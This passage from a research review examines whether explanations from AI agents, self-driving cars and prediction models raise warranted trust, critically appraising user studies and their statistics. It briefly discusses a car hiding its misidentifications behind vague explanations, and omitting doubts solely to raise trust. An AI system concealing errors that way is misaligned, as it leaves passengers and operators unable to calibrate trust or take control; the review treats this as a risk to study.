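The explainer finds the point in the tree where the path to the action separates from the path to the foil, and leaves out the reasons above that point. The paths to the two cards separate where the agent chooses a card, after it has settled on kitchen coffee, so its reasons for choosing kitchen coffee can't explain why it took one card and not the other.

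The paper doesn't work through the second foil, but the answer in the last column follows from its definitions. The path to the shop separates at the top of the tree, so no reasons drop out. The agent would tell someone who asked about the shop that Ann was out and that it prefers its own card, although neither has anything to do with the shop. If the person doesn't state a foil, the agent gives the same six reasons, because the explainer then considers the shop as one of the alternatives. The explanation in this example therefore gets shorter only if the person names an alternative close to what the agent did.

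The valuings also explain less than they seem to, because the explainer infers them from the choice. If the agent could have gone to the shop and didn't, the explainer concludes that it preferred the kitchen. The explainer would give the same reason for an agent that chose at random. Winikoff notes that designers can make these reasons more precise by adding the effects of each option, such as its cost and quality.

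The answer to a contrastive question also leaves out reasons that concern earlier steps. Winikoff assumes that someone who asks about an action found nothing odd in the actions before it. This is sensible if the person has been watching the agent, but a passenger who looked up from her phone only when the car braked may have missed the earlier step that explains the braking.

The car that braked for the box suits this method well. It changes lanes if the next lane is free and otherwise brakes, and a goal-plan tree can represent this rule as a choice between options in a fixed order. So the answer to "why brake instead of swerving?" is that the left lane was not free. The passenger would hear about the motorcyclist only if the condition in the tree were more detailed.

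Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each to find out how much shorter contrastive explanations usually are than full ones. The typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, so the difference in length increased with the size of the full explanation. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari produce similar answers by combining a record of what the agent did with the triggers and conditions in its plans.

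### Pancakes and rescue drones

Shorter explanations are not necessarily better, so Winikoff also tested them in an experiment. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. In one pancake scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. One group read the contrastive explanation, that the robot had no mixer. A second group read the full explanation, which added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and to make pancakes. A third group read only what the robot did.

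Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 respondents for failing at least one attention check, and another 27 because their answers to a single question about trust didn't match their answers to a longer questionnaire. That left 104 people. Judging by the averages in the paper, each group ended up with 34 or 35, so the excluded people probably didn't come mainly from one group. But the consistency check removed a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, and it could have excluded people because their trust changed from one scenario to the next.

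These are the median trust scores from the longer questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | No explanation | Full | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.5 |
| Rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.67 |

The paper gives the two figures for full explanations in one order when it compares them with contrastive explanations, and in the reverse order when it compares them with no explanation. In either order, they are the lowest in the table.

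People trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly different trust from no explanation. The result is therefore as much evidence that full explanations reduce trust as that contrastive ones increase it. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

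Compared with no explanation, full explanations lowered people's confidence that the system had done the right thing in two of the six scenarios (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Both scenarios involved actions that are hard to object to when left unexplained. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. In the other, the drone had a low battery and flew towards a charging station.

Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce trust if they are too long or complex. The wording Winikoff published with the paper also shows a mistake in some of the drone's full explanations. In two scenarios, the drone's job was to deliver supplies to a first responder, but the full explanation described the task as guiding the responder. The contrastive explanations did not mention the task. Some people may have trusted the drone less because they noticed the mistake, in which case the length of the explanation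 would have mattered less.

When all participants later compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. They preferred the full version for the spatula and the charging station, probably because of the foils. In the spatula scenario, the foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive explanation for flipping it was that the robot had a spatula. Winikoff points out that participants may not have had tossing in mind. The charging station seems an even clearer case. Most people would wonder why the drone was not guiding the responder, as it had agreed to do, and the answer is that its battery was low. But the foil was charging the battery, so the contrastive explanation was only that the drone was not yet at the charging station.

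None of the explanations in the experiment included a valuing. This is a pity, because an earlier survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations with valuings. It also found evidence that explanations with a single reason were too short, yet all three of the pancake robot's contrastive explanations gave only one.

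People who trusted technology more in general also tended to trust the robot more (a correlation of 0.52) and the drone more (0.38). Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the experiment can't show whether a contrastive explanation would have made people trust a faulty robot more. The participants also had nothing at stake, so on Jacovi and colleagues' account, their answers may not have measured trust at all.

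### Simulating other drives

A goal-plan tree lists the agent's own options, but what a car should do also depends on what other road users do, and nobody can write all of that down in advance. Gyevnar (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations*, describes a system that simulates it instead. The system is called CEMA, for "Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems". When a passenger asks about an action, CEMA does the following:

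1. It goes back to a moment before the action.
2. From there, it simulates many ways the drive could have continued, using a model of how likely each movement is.
3. It measures how strongly each feature of the simulated drives correlates with the action, and ranks the features accordingly.

The method follows a theory by the psychologists Quillien and Lucas, who propose that people select causes by imagining a range of situations close to the real one and picking whatever accompanies the outcome most consistently.

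Suppose CEMA simulates 100 versions of the drive with the box. A motorcyclist is on the left in 60 of them, and the car brakes in 57 of these. It also brakes in 3 of the 40 drives without a motorcyclist. The correlation between the motorcyclist and braking is 0.875, on a scale where 1 means they always go together. A pedestrian is on the pavement in half of the drives, and the car brakes equally often with and without the pedestrian, so the correlation between the pedestrian and braking is 0. CEMA would therefore tell the passenger about the motorcyclist.

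This approach can handle some cases where a but-for test fails. When two backup sensors both confirm the motorcyclist, removing either one doesn't change whether the vehicle brakes. But if the simulations include sensor errors, one sensor will sometimes miss the motorcyclist, and braking will then depend on the other. Each sensor's report therefore correlates with braking to some degree.

Correlation can miss a cause when another cause always takes over in its absence. In the earlier example of a taxi waiting to move into the left lane, suppose the taxi moves over in every simulated drive without a motorcyclist. The car then brakes in every drive, so nothing correlates with braking. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations like those behind Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. With such a model, an explainer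 could hold the taxi in its lane and show that the motorcyclist mattered. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* separates a decision's effect through other agents' reactions from its effect through the environment. This could help an investigator determine whether a crash happened because of the car's manoeuvre or because of another driver's response to it.

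*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) tested CEMA on four driving scenarios, with 100 simulated drives for each question. The causes it ranked highest agreed with experts' explanations, even when many irrelevant road users were nearby. The results were also robust to changes in the number of simulations and the accuracy of the traffic model. Agreement with experts is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful to the car's decision process, since an expert can give a sensible reason for a manoeuvre that the car made for another reason.

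In a study with 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly for correctness and relevance as explanations written by other participants. Gyevnar says that CEMA's explanations also had a positive effect on trust, but gives no figure. In a second 2024 paper, *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar says that the work had not sufficiently addressed trust calibration, and that the aim should be for people to know when not to trust a system.

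The second paper also gives an example of the conversations CEMA is meant to support. A car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. The passenger asks why, and hears that changing lanes was faster because the vehicle in front was slower. This answer combines a goal with an outside cause. She then asks what would have happened if the car had failed to detect another vehicle, and is told that it stays in its lane when it is uncertain about its surroundings. The second answer is more useful for calibrating her trust because she learns how the car behaves when its information is poor.

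### Arguing about a plan

A conversation can also let people object. The argument graph for the braking car is already structured as a dispute, in which the passenger argues for swerving and then doubts the sensor, and the car answers each point. The passenger could stop after hearing about the motorcyclist, while an engineer could also object that the two sensors share a power supply.

The University of Aberdeen's *Scrutable Autonomous Systems (SAsSy)* project applied this idea to plans. Its agents produce a plan by arguing with one another and justify the purpose of each step. A person can criticise the plan by suggesting an alternative and giving reasons, which the agents take into account as they continue planning. The university says the project dealt with systems in which many agents plan together, where it can be especially hard to see why they settled on a particular plan.

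Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues built a demonstrator that combines formal argumentation with software that writes ordinary sentences (*Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation*). *Argument based plan explanation* (2020) describes a prototype from the same project and its limitations.

People may not know which objections to raise. Mahesar, Hanheide and Parsons (2024) address this with argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, each with a set of critical questions. For example, a template might justify a step on the grounds that a later step depends on it. The matching question could be whether another step would serve the same purpose.

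In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren assume that a person and an agent may have different pictures of what happened. Each has a record of the beliefs, plans and outside events that they think led to the agent's action. They reveal these records to each other a little at a time until they find where the records differ. If a colleague asks why a coffee agent didn't go to Ann's office, the difference might be that the colleague thought Ann was in. The two may also disagree about what is in the agent's program. This dialogue explains surprising behaviour efficiently because it skips everything the person already had right.

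These dialogues also avoid a problem with Winikoff's foils, since the person doesn't have to name an alternative that happens to be close to the agent's action. But they take time, so they suit a delivery plan that someone can review beforehand, or an investigation afterwards, better than an emergency on the road. A demonstrator can show that software can hold such a conversation, but finding out whether people then trust the plan more requires an experiment.

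### What the world should have looked like

Some agents have neither a goal-plan tree nor arguments to show anyone. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, and the result is usually a neural network. Many such agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

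A world model can show what would have happened if the agent had done something else. It can't show what would have made the agent do it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, therefore trained a second model on the agent's experience in reverse. It takes a state and the action that led to it, and predicts the state before:

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

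If the passenger wanted the car to swerve, the first model would predict the scene after the swerve, with the car in the left lane. The reverse model would then produce a counterfactual explanation in the form of an image, showing the road just before the swerve, presumably with the left lane empty.

The reverse model predicts what usually came before an action, so the agent might not choose that action in the pictured scene. An explainer could check this by running the agent on the picture. The picture may also differ from the real scene in more ways than necessary, because the method doesn't search for the smallest change.

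Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people, who watched an agent try to make coffee in a simple video game with strange ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed an object, moved it or blocked the way to it, so that the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 participants also saw what the agent had expected at each of those moments.

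| Change to the game | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People with the pictures were also more satisfied, found the task less demanding and took no longer over it.

These are large differences, but the task favoured the pictures. Singh and colleagues had trained each agent on a single unchanging layout so that any change would confuse it. The agent's expectations therefore looked much like the original layout, and participants could spot the difference by comparing the two images. The study didn't test whether participants could predict what the agent would do next, or change its behaviour by rearranging the game, which is what the researchers hope the method will allow.

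People who saw the pictures also reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034). It isn't clear why they should have, since these agents had just failed four times and would fail again whenever anything moved. They may have been rating the error report instead of the agent. The questionnaire included the statement "I am wary of the tool", and a participant could reasonably have taken "the tool" to mean the report, which had been helpful. If participants did mean the agent, the pictures raised their trust in an unreliable system.

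### When the car gets its explanation wrong

The explanations in these experiments were mostly accurate, but a real car will sometimes misidentify what is in front of it or misreport its own behaviour. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested how inaccurate explanations affect trust when the car drives well.

In their experiment, 232 people, most of them young, watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. They saw each drive three times, each time with a different explanation, which the car both spoke and displayed. In one drive, the car slowed down for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation was that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. A second version gave the wrong reason, that a cyclist was crossing. A third also gave the wrong action, that the car was merging right.

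| Average rating (0 to 10, except where shown) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between the versions were highly significant. The last row surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving had not changed, but the participants' reaction seems reasonable. If a car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, either its explainer is faulty or the car has misidentified the pedestrian. A passenger can't tell which, and the second possibility is a good reason to doubt the car's driving. Participants also watched the same drive three times, which may have made them pay more attention to the explanations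 than they would on a real journey.

Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether the danger of the wrongly announced action mattered. When the action would have caused a crash, people were less satisfied with the explanation and less confident in the driving. In the paper's discussion, the researchers also write that people were far less comfortable relying on the car, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

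Despite the errors, participants trusted self-driving cars in general about as much after the experiment as before. The only change was that they felt they understood less about why such cars make their decisions.

Every version of the drives included an explanation, so the experiment shows that wrong explanations are worse than accurate ones but can't show that accurate ones are better than no explanation. Even with accurate explanations, people chose to rely on the car only about a third of the time. These choices were stated preferences, since nobody could take the wheel.

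A car can hide its mistakes by giving vague explanations. If it calls both vans and buses "vehicles", passengers can't tell when it has mistaken one for the other. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested vague and specific explanations with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three drives of about four minutes. On one drive, the explanations were vague enough to hide any errors. On the other two they were specific, and some contained mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist: 1 of 22 explanations on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. The mistakes never affected the driving.

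| Average rating (1 to 7) | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

When half of the specific explanations were wrong, people felt less safe and more anxious than when only one was wrong, and more anxious than when the explanations were vague. People felt almost equally safe with vague explanations and with mostly correct specific ones, and the difference was not significant, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that vague explanations made people feel less safe.

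People wanted to take over more strongly when the explanations were full of errors than when they were vague. The paper reports a p-value of 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons, but its rankings suggest that this is the uncorrected value. The corrected value would be about 0.05, which makes the result borderline.

Vague explanations therefore seem to spare passengers some anxiety without making them feel less safe. But if a car misidentified half of what it detected, passengers would have good reason to be anxious, and vague explanations would hide the errors from them. Omeiza and colleagues point out that information about such errors could help remote operators know when to take control and help developers improve the system. The same car might reasonably give a more specific explanation to an operator than to a passenger.

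Explanations can also be useful without affecting trust. Winikoff cites an earlier driving study by Omeiza and other colleagues, in which people given contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

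## Do counterfactual and argument-based explanations of predictions raise trust?

Most research on explanation and trust concerns single predictions, such as the price of a house or a patient's risk of cancer, rather than the actions of robots and self-driving cars. Explanations of predictions are easier to test because researchers can show many people the same prediction with different explanations.

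### The average across 90 studies

The correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust comes from a very mixed set of studies. Atf and Lewis found 1,305 papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both topics, and kept the 90 that reported suitable statistics. Their main model, which allows for real differences between studies, gives an average correlation of 0.196, with a 95% interval of 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.194 and a slightly different interval. It also calls the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but on its own scale anything below 0.3 is weak.)

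The narrow interval reflects how precisely the average was estimated, not how similar the studies were. About 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. The estimated variance of the true correlations is 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If these correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability could therefore be almost unrelated to trust in one setting and moderately related to it in another, and a designer can't tell from the average which setting they are in.

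We also can't conclude from a pooled correlation that explanations caused the trust. Atf and Lewis looked for statistics that included composite reliability, which measures how consistently the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing, so many of the correlations are probably between how explainable people rated a system and how much they said they trusted it. Someone who likes a system for other reasons may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis describe an app in Vienna that showed people their carbon footprints. Its users appreciated the detailed explanations of the calculations, but trusted the app mostly because they believed researchers had made it rather than a company.

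The average is even less informative about counterfactuals, which are not among the main explanation methods that the paper lists for its 90 studies. Those methods include scores for the importance of each feature and models simple enough to read directly. To find out whether counterfactuals raise trust, researchers have to give them to some people and not to others.

### House prices

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI model, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group saw the model's predictions without explanations. The second also saw how much each feature of the house had contributed to the prediction. The third saw a "point" counterfactual, which described the most similar house that the model would value at €50,000 less. The fourth saw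 an "interval" counterfactual, which gave a range for each feature instead of a single value.

For Alice, the refused loan applicant, a point counterfactual would be an income of $40,000 with one year in her job. An interval counterfactual could be an income of $40,000 to $50,000 with one to three years in her job, because the lender would accept every combination within those ranges.

The experiment had three parts:

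1. For 20 houses, people saw the features, the model's prediction and any explanation. They estimated the true price and then learned what it was.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features, and had to estimate both the true price and the model's prediction. They then saw both answers and any explanation.
3. For the last 30 houses, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. The researchers hid three of the ten features for half of these houses.

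In the third part, larger errors reduced people's chances of winning a £50 gift card. This gave them something to lose, which Jacovi and colleagues consider necessary for trust. The choice also measured reliance directly, without a questionnaire.

The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation. A negative number in the second column means smaller errors, on a standardised scale.

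| Explanation | Error in the first part | Relied on the model more, all features visible? | Relied on it more, three features hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 (p = 0.163) | no | no |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 (p = 0.079) | no | no |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 (p < 0.05) | yes (p < 0.01) | no |

Only interval counterfactuals had a significant effect, and their effect on reliance disappeared when features were hidden. In that condition, every group chose the model more than half the time. People who know too little to make their own estimate may rely on the model whether or not they have seen it explained.

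Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the explanation types, so their results don't support their claim to "clearly show the superiority" of interval explanations over the others. In the first part, point counterfactuals reduced errors by three quarters as much as interval counterfactuals, a reduction that narrowly missed significance. The experiment is evidence that interval explanations are better than no explanation, but it leaves open whether they are better than point counterfactuals.

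It is also unclear why the intervals increased reliance. People saw no explanations while they were choosing, so the effect must have come from something they learned earlier. But in the second part, no group was significantly better than the others at predicting the model's output. The intervals may have made the model seem more useful without giving people a better idea of how it worked.

Relying on the model was usually sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers tested only one model, so the intervals might increase reliance on a bad model just as much.

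Earlier results on counterfactuals and trust were mixed. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people gave an average trust score of 26.2 after seeing counterfactuals and 20.2 after seeing causal explanations. The difference is large, but counterfactuals scored only slightly higher than the plain descriptions that a third group saw instead of explanations, and causal explanations scored lower than those descriptions. As with Winikoff's robots, the favoured kind of explanation had its largest advantage over another kind that people trusted less than no explanation.

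The thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports a different method, which explains a model's large forecasting errors by identifying unusual input values. The method helped people understand the errors but did not change their trust in the model or their support for using it. This may not be a failure, because trust could fall on unusual cases and rise on ordinary ones without changing a single overall score.

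### Letting people ask

A counterfactual might have more effect if people could ask about the changes that interest them. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, tested this with a loan-approval game. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.98 among players who received no explanation, 3.51 among those who saw which features mattered most, 3.87 among those who saw a more detailed explanation, and 4.22 among those who could query the model themselves.

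These results come from only 15 people, about four in each group. The paper says this was enough to detect medium-sized effects, but comparing four groups for an effect of that size takes well over a hundred people. The paper also reports that the differences were significant (p < 0.05), but the published averages and standard deviations would give a p-value of about 0.1 if the groups were about equal in size and each person counted once. The paper's calculation may have counted each person's ratings of two different models separately.

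The best part of the design was its use of two models, one right about 90% of the time and the other about 65%, because the study could have shown whether explanations raised trust only in the better one. Sunny gives no separate averages for the two models, but it does report that players were more accepting of the worse one if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. That is the opposite of what a designer should want, though with so few people it is only an anecdote.

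In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) used a chatbot to deliver counterfactuals about heart disease. A standard algorithm found changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk, and a language model turned them into step-by-step advice and answered follow-up questions. This could help filter out absurd suggestions, such as telling an overweight patient to exercise less.

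All 34 participants used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether using it raised trust. It compared 14 people who had little or no experience with chatbots to 20 who had used them before. The experienced users scored about 19% higher on questions about the patient's risk and how to reduce it (p = 0.006). The novices rated their understanding of the advice about 11% lower and their trust in the chatbot 3% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

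The experienced users and novices differed more in their behaviour than in their ratings. About 65% of the experienced users looked at the accompanying charts to check the advice, compared with 29% of the novices. One experienced user tested the chatbot by asking it what a ballpoint pen was for. One novice trusted it because they "did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it". Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that the novices relied on the chatbot too much, but did not measure this. The researchers saw no made-up answers in the conversations.

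### When an explanation contains the answer

Explanations can also raise trust by making a system more useful. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to operate a simulated egg-cooking machine. An optimisation program recommended settings for six properties, such as the egg's mass and the altitude, but its recommendations were slightly wrong. Participants had five attempts to adjust them to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg.

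Each participant cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them. A third saw the explanations as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as ordinary sentences. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. The average trust score rose from 58.6 to 61.2, a statistically significant increase, but only of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The three formats did not differ significantly in their effect on trust or success.

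The explanations could also correct the recommendations. For an ostrich egg, the program recommended a yolk temperature of 63 degrees, while the explanation in sentences gave a range of 61 to 62. The correct value was 62, so the explanation left the person with little to work out. People had good reason to trust a system that gave them such useful information, but this doesn't show that they would trust it more for explaining a prediction they couldn't improve.

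The order of the tasks is another problem, because the eggs without explanations always came first. By the second half, people had already practised on four eggs, including one in a training task. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to limit learning, but they had no group that cooked all of them without explanations. Some of the increase in trust may have come from getting used to the machine.

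These explanations gave people ranges of values likely to produce the outcome they wanted. They resemble intervals in that respect, but they were not counterfactuals.

### Words, charts and cancer risk

The format of an explanation seemed to matter in a study of medical predictions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In the study, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read about fictitious patients.

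One of the two explanation methods, Occlusion-1, is close to a counterfactual. For each feature, it calculates how the predicted risk would change if that feature had a healthy baseline value and the others stayed the same. For example, a 65-year-old heavy smoker had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Difficulty swallowing accounted for 30.8 percentage points of this, so without it her predicted risk would have been about 1%. The other method, SHAP, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between her risk and a healthy person's among all the features.

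Participants rated how much they would trust each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10. Both the public and the medical students gave Occlusion-1 about 0.4 points more than SHAP. However, everyone saw SHAP as charts, while half saw Occlusion-1 as charts and half saw it as text. The text version did significantly better than the SHAP charts only among the public, and the chart version did so only among the medical students. It is therefore unclear whether people were responding to the content or the format.

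Most of them probably didn't understand either. When the researchers asked them to pick the correct description of the percentages from four options, only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only for Occlusion-1. The percentages are easy to misread. Those for the five features that raised the smoker's risk add up to about 111 percentage points, more than three times her actual risk, because removing any one of several features would have removed much of the same risk.

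The ratings also measure trust in the explanation rather than in QCancer, and nobody saw a prediction without an explanation. An earlier study by Pálfi and colleagues tested a simple chart on family doctors using QCancer, and it increased neither their trust in the tool nor their use of it. Rago and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors diagnosing heart disease found that charts and written counterfactuals did not reduce their uncertainty as they had hoped.

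### Do people judge arguments as the theory predicts?

An explanation based on an argument graph can also fail because its labels, though correct according to Dung's theory, might not match what people find convincing. In the car's graph, for example, the second sensor's confirmation (E) defeats the doubt about the first (D), so the motorcyclist's presence (C) is "in", exactly as if nobody had raised the doubt. Researchers call this *reinstatement*.

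In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan and colleagues found that people became less confident in an argument after reading an objection to it. Their confidence rose again after they read a reply to the objection, but it did not recover completely.

Graphs with numerical strengths can represent this better than labels. Suppose the base scores are 0.9 for C, 0.5 for D and 0.9 for E. Under the DF-QuAD rule, C has a strength of 0.9 if nobody mentions the doubt, D, 0.45 if D stands unanswered, and 0.855 once E answers it. The formula gets the direction of these changes right, although a real passenger might recover much less of her confidence.

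An explanation that raises a doubt and answers it could leave a passenger less confident than one that never mentions the doubt, so a designer who only wanted to raise trust would leave the doubt out. But if the doubt is about a sensor that is unreliable at times, the passenger who hears about it understands the system more accurately.

Rahwan and colleagues also studied a case in which Dung's semantics give different results. Suppose someone says the left lane was empty, one witness says there was a red motorcycle in it, and another says there was a blue one. The witnesses contradict each other, but if either is right, the lane was not empty. The grounded extension leaves everything undecided, while both preferred extensions reject the claim that the lane was empty. In experiments with this structure, known as floating reinstatement, people's confidence recovered about as much as it did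 with a single reply, which favours preferred semantics.

In a later study, *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each. Grounded semantics and the newer CF2, which treats circles of attacks differently from Dung's four semantics, predicted people's judgements best. Some participants seemed to follow a simple strategy that matched grounded semantics, and others a more demanding one closer to CF2. If people differ this much, no single semantics will produce explanations that everyone finds natural. A chain like the car's avoids this problem because it contains no circle of attacks.

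*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, 2014) presented people with formal arguments in plain English. Participants agreed with the theory in most cases. The exceptions seemed to arise because they used their own knowledge of the topic, which was not in the formal arguments. A passenger who believes that all such sensors fail in heavy rain likewise has an argument against E that the car's graph doesn't contain, so she may reject an explanation that is correct by its own rules. An explainer could address her argument only if she had a way to state it.

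### Questioning the explanation

*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, by Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues, describes ways for people to respond to an explanation. In its main example, a program classifies a beer as a Blanche because its colour is pale and its bitterness is low. A user can ask why it isn't a stout, and learns that it would be a stout if its colour were black and its bitterness high. They can also ask what bitterness means, what range of values counts as high, or whether there is another explanation.

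The approach takes its model of dialogue from argumentation theory, but its counterfactuals come from a decision tree rather than a graph of arguments. Each path from the top of the tree to a final classification is a list of conditions. The explainer finds the path to the other classification that differs least from the actual path, then puts its conditions into words.

The researchers collected 60 conversations about a beer, a basketball player's position and a thyroid patient's diagnosis, and some people took part in more than one. Users asked for an explanation in 57 of the conversations and made 331 requests in total. They accepted the program's classification in nearly all the conversations, usually straight after a counterfactual. Only one user accepted it straight after the basic explanation of why the program had chosen it.

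The counterfactuals may have convinced people, but the order of the conversation could explain this result equally well. People generally heard the basic explanation first and then asked for more, so later explanations were more likely to come just before their decision. Alternative counterfactuals were also the most common trigger for rejecting the classification. The study had no group without explanations, and one participant wrote that they had believed the system from the start because it "had the numbers".

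All three classifications were correct, so people who accepted them made the right choice. But the basketball classifier was right only 54% of the time in tests. One participant in that scenario knew nothing about basketball and accepted the answer because the explanations were convincing. For a different player, the program could have given the same style of explanation for a wrong answer. Another participant, in the beer scenario, wanted to know how probable the prediction was, but the dialogue could not provide this. The probability would have been more useful than another counterfactual for deciding how far to trust the program.

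*Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Stepin, 2023) also reports two surveys in which people who knew about beer rated counterfactuals presented without a conversation. Stepin devised a score for perceived complexity, based on an explanation's length and the number of descriptive terms available for its features. People found the more complex explanations much less readable and relevant but somewhat more informative. Complexity did not correlate with how trustworthy they found an explanation. Shortening a counterfactual may therefore make it easier to read without making people trust it more.

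Other argumentative dialogues have been tested less or have a different aim. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) describes a protocol called Explanation-Question-Response, whose designers left user studies for later. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) includes experiments with people, but its dialogues aim to help a person understand an AI agent's decision by resolving differences in what the two know. Better understanding could raise or lower trust, depending on the decision.

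### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published trial that compares counterfactuals from an argument graph with ordinary ones. Such a trial would be hard to design because the two methods can produce the same sentence. Sakama's edit to the car's graph and a search for the nearest input with a different output could both produce the explanation that the car would have swerved if there had been no motorcyclist on the left. If the passenger sees only that sentence, the method that produced it can't affect her trust.

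A useful trial would therefore vary what else people see. One group could read the sentence alone, a second could also see the chain of arguments behind it, and a third could question each argument. Comparing these groups with a fourth that gets no explanation would show whether any of the explanations raised trust, which Stepin's conversations and the heart-disease chatbot could not show. The second and third groups would learn that someone might doubt the first sensor. If Rahwan and colleagues' results carry over, those groups might trust the car less than the first group does, despite seeing more of the reasoning behind its decision.

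## How can a study tell whether trust is warranted?

A trial could show that an argument-based explanation raises trust without showing whether the added trust was warranted. To find that out, researchers have to know when the system was wrong and record what people did in those cases. They also have to choose their measure carefully, because the same behaviour can look like a success on one measure and a failure on another.

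### One set of results, several verdicts

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from a system that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, they follow 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Because the questions are yes-or-no, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the question right.

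| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All advice followed (of 100) | 64 | 88 |
| Correct final answers | 56 + 12 = 68 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| Gap between the rates for right and wrong advice | 30 points | 10 points |

Reliance rose from 64 cases to 88, and accuracy rose less, from 68 to 76. A researcher who measured only one of these would miss that the explanations made people much worse at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy rose only because the system is usually right, so even people who follow it blindly score higher when they follow it more often. Someone who always followed it would score 80, with a gap of zero. To beat 80, people would have to be right more than half the time when they reject the advice, and in both conditions they are right only a third of the time.

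The improvement in accuracy also depends on how good the system is. If it is right in a share $p$ of cases, the explanations change accuracy by

$$0.2\,p - 0.4\,(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. With a system that is right in 60 of 100 cases, the same explanations would lower accuracy from 66 to 62.

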